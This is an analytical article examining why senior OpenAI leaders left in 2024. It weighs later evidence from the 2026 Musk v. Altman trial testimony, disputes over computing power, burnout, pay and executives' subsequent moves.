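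The report is better sourced than most accounts of morale at OpenAI, because The Information had seen the memo and spoken to two people who had worked at the company. The memo shows that at least one employee felt strongly enough to write to her colleagues, but not how many agreed with her. Comparing promotion and departure rates for men and women would test the complaint better. The memo concerned what the loss of Murati and Weng meant for the women who remained, and Palazzolo did not present gender as the reason either had left.

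## What later evidence says about the 2024 reports

Most insiders who described OpenAI's management in 2024 did so anonymously, but in May 2026 some of the central figures described it under oath. Musk had sued the company in 2024, arguing that it had improperly abandoned its charitable purpose, and the trial of Musk v. Altman in Oakland, California, made internal documents and testimony public. Much of this material concerned Murati, who by then ran a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab.

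Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported that the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim. The jury did not have to decide whether Altman managed his executives badly, so the testimony is more useful here than the verdict.

### Turf wars and the trial record

Murati testified that Altman pitted executives against one another and undermined her role as technology chief, according to *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, a Reuters report in The Standard. She objected to his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." This could easily cause turf wars, because two executives could each believe they had the chief executive's approval and see the other as overstepping.

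Murati's testimony closely matches the worry that the staff churn report attributed to OpenAI's former board members, but it is partly the same evidence. According to Field's account of the trial in The Verge, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, the board had questioned Murati in the fall of 2023, and Toner testified that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own. The allegation is better supported than it was in 2024 because a named witness has now made it under oath, but her concerns had already informed the board's.

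The best evidence is a list of complaints that Murati wrote in September 2022 and apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people caused "chaos and churn," and that staff kept having to change priorities. She also objected to hearing about his concerns with her area from others, and asked him to come to her directly. She wrote the list more than a year before the November 2023 crisis and had no rival company then, whereas in 2026 she had a commercial interest in how OpenAI looked.

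The document also suggests that Altman was at least going around Murati himself, which bears on whether he was delegating disputes to her or letting people go around her. The claim that he avoided difficult decisions has less support. Murati's testimony that she had been asking him to "lead with clarity" fits that claim, but an executive who keeps changing priorities is making too many decisions.

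None of this explains why anyone left in 2024. The complaints date from two years before Murati resigned, and the text messages Field describes are from the days after Altman's firing. Murati was the first to sign the staff letter against the board, and she stayed for ten months after Altman returned. An old grievance may eventually have led her to leave, or she may have come to tolerate it.

Murati described her concerns in the 2022 document as "completely management related," which is a reason not to interpret her exit as a protest about safety. But she also testified, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*, that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no." Her testimony lends some weight to the Journal's and Fortune's accounts of pressure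 on safety work, but it adds little to the report that Efrati signed.

A month before the trial, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They described memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations," according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The investigation and the trial probably drew on some of the same material, since by some accounts Murati supplied much of the content of Sutskever's 52-page memo to the board. Because Amodei had left years before 2024, the memos support the idea that senior people had long distrusted Altman, but not the idea that this distrust caused the later departures.

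Altman told the magazine that safety researchers had left because his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This explanation is plausible for Leike, but Murati, McGrew and Zoph were not safety researchers.

### A later fight over computing power

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to the language models behind ChatGPT, and that senior staff had left as a result. The story, which the Irish Times ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, cites ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits," and people close to the company said that executives often refused researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too little to test an idea.

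The main example was Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led work on reasoning and left in January after seven years. He wanted to study how a model can keep learning from new data without losing what it has already learned. People close to him said leaders rejected his requests for computing power and staff, which ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki reportedly thought OpenAI's existing methods were more promising than Tworek's approach.

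Mark Chen, by then chief research officer, rejected the story's characterization. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects. He gave no breakdown. Both accounts could be true, because the research he described would include long-term work on language models, while the unhappy researchers were working on something else.

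In this dispute, as in the one in 2024, people fought over computing power at a company under commercial pressure. Zaremba had described such a fight with Zoph over the work that became o1. But the staff churn report blamed Altman for leaving hard decisions to others, whereas in 2026 the research leaders evidently decided against Tworek. His disagreement was about which line of research would work, not about rushed launches or safety tests, and a well-run laboratory can have such disagreements too.

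The other two departures in the story fit its theme less well than Tworek's, the only one that looks like a turf war. Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, went to Anthropic after being assigned to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, a task two people called "impossible." The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that OpenAI was favoring research that promoted the company over impartial work. Commercial priorities may lie behind all three exits.

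### Burnout

The clearest later evidence of burnout comes from Thinking Machines Lab, which Weng co-founded with Murati after leaving OpenAI. Weng resigned in July 2026 because of her health. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and that the stress and workload were "beyond what my health can sustain physically," according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. The lab had been hurrying to finish Inkling, its first open-weight model, which others can download and run themselves.

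Weng's statement is good evidence that the race to release models can exhaust a senior researcher, but it covers only her last seven months at the startup, not OpenAI in 2024. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining to work on using AI to build better AI. Her return makes it less likely that the company had worn her out in 2024, although she had said that being a co-founder was part of the strain and that she wanted a narrower job.

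Murati's 2022 complaints are more relevant. She described a habit at OpenAI of trying to do everything quickly under constant pressure, which makes widespread exhaustion there more believable. But if the pressure was already constant in 2022, it can't explain by itself why three leaders resigned on one day two years later. It is still plausible that burnout was widespread at the company, but unproven that it caused any of the September exits.

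### What the leavers did next

In the Bloomberg interview *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (June 2026), Emily Chang asked Murati whether she had left OpenAI running towards something or away from something. Murati replied that it was "most definitely" towards something, but added "once I figured out what the thing was." She may have resigned before she knew what she wanted to do, in which case the startup is a better explanation for what she did next than for why she left.

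Murati added that she had formed a strong view of how people should develop AI, and that a new company let her act on it. The staff churn report's headline listed three causes, and this kind of ambition was not among them. Her actions are consistent with this reason, though it is a flattering one and she needed to recruit staff and impress investors. Sherwood News reported that 20 former OpenAI employees joined her when she announced the company. The company released its first model for broad use in July 2026, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*. When Chang asked whether people should trust Altman, Murati talked about checks and balances instead.

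Schulman joined Murati early in 2025, according to *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* (Goldman, 2025). He had spent only five months at Anthropic. This makes his farewell note from August 2024 look incomplete, since he had named Anthropic as the place to pursue alignment research. He may have got a better offer or missed his old colleagues. Either way, his willingness to work for Murati suggests that she wasn't the reason he left OpenAI.

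McGrew moved further from the AI labs by co-founding Arda, which aims to bring AI to manufacturing and was seeking $70 million at a $700 million valuation, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing*. In an interview published by Sequoia Capital, he argued that the main ideas needed for AGI already exist. That belief might explain why he would rather apply AI than run a research group, but this is a guess. His exit remains the least explained of the three in September.

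### Pay and the return to OpenAI

Zoph became a co-founder and chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, then returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with Metz and another researcher, Sam Schoenholz. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a report in Core Memory that Murati told her staff she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct." But Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, wrote to her own staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, that Murati fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics.

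In both versions Murati fired Zoph, but the reasons differ. Publicly, Murati wrote only that the company had "parted ways" with him, Bloomberg Law reported, while Simo wrote that his hiring had been in the works for several weeks. Each woman had a company's interests to protect, and the allegation is too vague for outsiders to judge. It also has no bearing on why Zoph left OpenAI in 2024.

People rarely go back to an employer they consider intolerable, so Zoph's reasons for leaving OpenAI were probably ones that time, money or a different job could overcome, but his return doesn't show what they were. He came back to report to Simo on the product side, not to Chen in research, so if fights over research computing had driven him out, the new job might have spared him most of them. People who return are also a biased sample, because those with the deepest grievances are the least likely to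 do so. Zoph left OpenAI again in June 2026, after about five months, according to *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026).

Money influenced some of these later moves. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages," but also mentioned frustration at the startup over its product plans. Murati suggested that pay is rarely the only factor, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that researchers also care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to choose their methods.

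Pay offers grew enormously between 2024 and 2026, with Meta's packages reportedly reaching nine figures. Two former OpenAI employees told Forlini that many staff, including some outside the leadership, had made around $10 million from a recent share buyout. OpenAI was evidently willing to make its people rich by then, but the market had changed too much for this to show whether they had felt underpaid in 2024. The September report's claim about compensation demands has therefore gained no direct support, though nothing has contradicted it.

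### Whether the leadership settled

The August report's statement that OpenAI's leadership had "yet to stabilize" looked right within eight weeks, when Murati, McGrew and Zoph resigned. The longer record is mixed, but the top of the research organization has been steadier than the 2024 reports might have led readers to expect. Pachocki and Chen, who took charge of research in 2024, were still running it in February 2026. Altman was still chief executive and Brockman still president that August.

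Turnover continued elsewhere. Forlini's list for 2026 includes three executives who announced their exits in April, followed by Simo and the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, in July and Brad Lightcap in August. Lightcap joined in 2018 and was chief operating officer until April. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left after less than a year, so the November 2023 crisis can hardly have driven her out. Simo stepped back after a flare-up of a chronic illness. Not all of these exits can reasonably be counted as proof that the leadership never recovered from Altman's firing.

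Departures from other AI laboratories can now be compared with OpenAI's, which was not possible in August 2024. By May 2026, 13 of the 42 founding members of Thinking Machines Lab had left, and that summer Google lost two prominent researchers to rivals in a single month. The comparison is rough, because small startups are more volatile than large companies and rivals were bidding harder for researchers than in 2024. Still, it makes it harder to conclude from the number of departures alone that there was something unusual about OpenAI.

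### Efrati's coverage since 2025

In May 2025, after OpenAI decided not to split from its nonprofit, Efrati, Palazzolo and Natasha Mascarenhas wrote "What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means" for the AI Agenda newsletter. Another item on Efrati's author page at The Information called the decision a partial victory for Musk. It was sensible to call the victory partial, since Musk continued his lawsuit and lost a year later.

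When Murati, McGrew and Zoph left, OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control, a plan it later abandoned, at least in its original form. Altman denied that the plan had caused their resignations, and the later reversal is not evidence that he was wrong.

The other OpenAI stories listed beside it concern a social feature for ChatGPT, AI that comes up with new ideas, and the effect of tariffs on a data center that Oracle was planning for OpenAI. Efrati shared the byline on the new-ideas story with Palazzolo. None of these stories covers why OpenAI's leaders left. The Information also reported Weng's return in 2026, but Axios and The Next Web credited the outlet without naming a reporter.
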